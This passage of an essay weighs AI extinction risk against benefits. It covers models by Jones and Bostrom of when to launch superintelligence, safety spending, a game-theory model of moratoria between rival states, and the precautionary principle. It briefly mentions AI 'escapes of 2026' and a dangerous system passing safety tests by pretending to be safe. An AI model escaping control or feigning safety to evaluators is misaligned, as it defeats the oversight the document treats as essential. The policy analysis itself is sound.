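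| *γ* | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives change the answer much more than wealth does when *γ* is 2 or 3. The benefit of a lower death rate isn't capped in this way, because it gives people more of what extinction would take away. But the last column assumes that AI would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and nobody knows whether it would. The first column is more suitable for people who expect only better gadgets from AI.

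Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, but many people think extinction is much worse because nobody would be left to recover. Jones accepts that this view could justify more caution.

These limits apply to a choice between using AI and giving it up permanently. A two-year delay would sacrifice much less. If AI raised growth from 2 to 10 per cent, the delay would leave people about 15 per cent poorer at each later date than without it. Even when *γ* is 1, the loss is only about 0.16 on the scale where life today is worth 6. Counting growth alone, a delay that removed all the risk would therefore be worthwhile if the risk were above about 2.7 per cent. If the delay removed only a tenth of the risk, the risk would have to be above about 27 per cent.

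Houlden (2024) summarizes Jones's paper and extends it to include growth that doesn't depend on AI and the option of pausing. These additions weaken the case for accepting large risks. Houlden later found an error in the code that calculated the best length of pause, and in the corrected version pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### The people who would die waiting

Bostrom takes the argument about longer lives furthest. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids dying in surgery, but the disease will eventually kill him.

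Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

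The simple calculation also offers only two choices, launching now or never. Bostrom's later models allow people to wait while researchers make the system safer. Some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

| Risk if launched now | Safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
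| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

In the model behind these figures, one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about a fortieth of its current value. If the risk is 20 per cent, the wait must raise that chance from 80 per cent to at least 82.

But one in 40 is much higher than the real death rate. It implies about 200 million deaths a year, while 170,000 a day adds up to 62 million. Bostrom gets the higher rate by spreading deaths evenly over the 40 years, although most people alive today are young enough that they will die late in that period. At the real rate, far fewer people die during a short delay. With that rate, the same formula lengthens the eight-month wait in the table to about 11 years, or somewhat less if we allow for today's population growing older. When the risk is 5 per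 cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best choice under the formula is still to launch at once.

Bostrom thinks safety research will be most productive once researchers can study the system they are worried about. So in many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then wait for months or a few years before fully deploying it. This supports pausing late in development more than pausing now. The plan also requires developers to keep control of the finished system while they study it, which is harder to count on after the escapes of 2026.

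The best time to launch also differs between people. Someone who is old or seriously ill has less to lose from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, and may not live to benefit from a late one. But not every older person wants to hurry. Häggström was 58 when he wrote in *Full speed ahead* that AI might kill him before he is 65. He calls arguments for accelerating it abhorrent in present circumstances.

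In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. He notes that when he counted future generations in 2003, he reached a very different result, that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. A critic on LessWrong says the paper assumes away most of the moral and practical problems, and predicts that people will quote it to support acceleration anyway. The reply was that counting only existing people may not be the right view all things considered, but that its implications are still worth working out.

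A more basic difficulty is that the gamble may also harm people who never accepted it. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept an even higher risk. A dying billionaire might reasonably accept a 50 per cent risk to his own life, but that doesn't give him the right to impose it on everyone else.

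### What reducing the risk is worth

Governments can also spend money to make AI safer while development continues. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of their national income to limit the danger, mostly by reducing economic activity.

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average annual income of $85,000. How much of that a government should spend depends on what the money achieves. If *s* is the share of national income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

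*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

*Effectiveness* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and the value of life is again measured in years of consumption. Using cautious figures of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 per cent for the risk and 180 for the value of life, Jones gets spending of about 1.8 per cent of national income a year.

In Jones's main case the answer is 15.8 per cent a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Most of the increase comes from assuming that spending works much better, with an effectiveness of about 0.28, a number nobody has measured. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, and the average answer was 8.1 per cent. In a third of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026)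 that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

At the same value of life, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10,000 a person, or about 12 per cent of one year's national income. A two-year halt that achieved this would be worthwhile for Americans if it cost them less than about 6 per cent of their income each year. If safety spending could achieve the same reduction for less, the halt would be a worse choice even if its benefits exceeded its costs.

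### When rival states would both stop

The discussion so far has assumed a single decision-maker who weighs the risk for everyone. A state with a rival must also consider what the rival will do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to analyze when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest.

In their game, two states each choose to race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced keeps control only with probability *s*, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85. A winner that paused always keeps control.

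Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, pausing is in the state's own interest when

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1.

If its rival races, pausing is in its interest only when

*C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1.

*B* measures how much racing helps. It equals (1 − *s*) / *σ*, where *σ* is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

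Suppose that the states are equally matched, the winner takes everything and *σ* is 0.1. Racing against a state that pauses then raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The first condition requires *C* to be at least 1.6, and the second requires it to be at least 8.9. If *C* is 5, a state can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | −0.43 |
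| **State races** | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Each state does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so neither gains by breaking a pause it expects the other to keep, or by stopping when it expects the other to race. This is a problem of trust, which inspections and believable promises could solve. If *C* were below 1.6, both would race, and if it were above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did.

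A country that thinks losing control would kill its whole population might easily put *C* above 8.9, since even a complete defeat by its rival would leave people alive. A country that fears subjugation almost as much as extinction would put *C* much lower. Agreement is harder when the race is unequal. If one state would win 73 per cent of the time on equal terms, the weaker one will join a pause only when *C* is at least 2.8, because it would probably lose if it paused.

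All the inputs are guesses. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent risk of racing loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If that risk were 5 per cent, the two thresholds would be 2.9 and 5.2. If the winner's advantage were 0.7 instead of 1, the first threshold in the original example would fall to 0.8.

More seriously, the model makes pausing look too attractive. In it, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and loses nothing by waiting. A real moratorium might last for decades or end before anyone finds a safe method. The paper is also an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The paper still refutes the claim that self-interest must lead states to race. Showing that a moratorium would serve them now would require evidence of how governments weigh losing control of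 AI against losing to a rival.

### Precaution and very small probabilities

Some people would rather rely on the *precautionary principle* than on such uncertain numbers. It says, roughly, that governments may act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised strong versions of this principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that regulation creates dangers of its own, so a rule against taking any serious risk would forbid both acting and doing nothing. Applied to AI, such a rule would forbid building a system that might kill everyone and also delaying one that might cure cancer.

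Sunstein defends narrower principles for catastrophic and irreversible harm. When officials can't assign probabilities to outcomes, they may sometimes choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, provided the precaution doesn't cost too much or create a comparable danger. When a harm is irreversible, they should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open, as an investor pays for the right to decide later.

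A halt is easier to undo than an escape, so the case for a halt is stronger than an ordinary comparison of losses would suggest. But keeping options open is valuable only if people learn something while they wait. Bostrom similarly finds that a fixed delay is worse than launching sooner when safety tests go well and later when they go badly. In one of his scenarios, such tests lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. The tests can do this only if a dangerous system can't pass them by pretending to be safe.

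Critics worry that reasoning about catastrophes can justify anything. Suppose the future could contain 10 million billion people. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10 million lives on average. By this reasoning, governments could demand enormous sacrifices to prevent disasters that will almost certainly never happen. Philosophers call a similar problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a huge reward.

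Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, accept that arguments based on future generations can demand too much from people alive today, and that democratic governments can't use them to guide policy. But they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* also objects to a special framework for AI, but opposes the case for delay. Ordinary methods therefore don't settle the dispute, though they do limit the estimated benefit of reducing the risk. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, reducing the risk by one in a billion saves eight lives on average, which can't justify an enormous sacrifice.

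Current estimates of the danger are far too large to dismiss on these grounds. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent implies an average loss of 30 million lives among people now living. People accept expensive precautions against much smaller risks in aviation and medicine. The estimates may be badly wrong, but that does not justify ignoring risks of this size.

The objection is much stronger against a halt that would barely reduce the danger. If one country's halt lowered the risk by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average, but the two-year delay in the example would lead to 12 million deaths.
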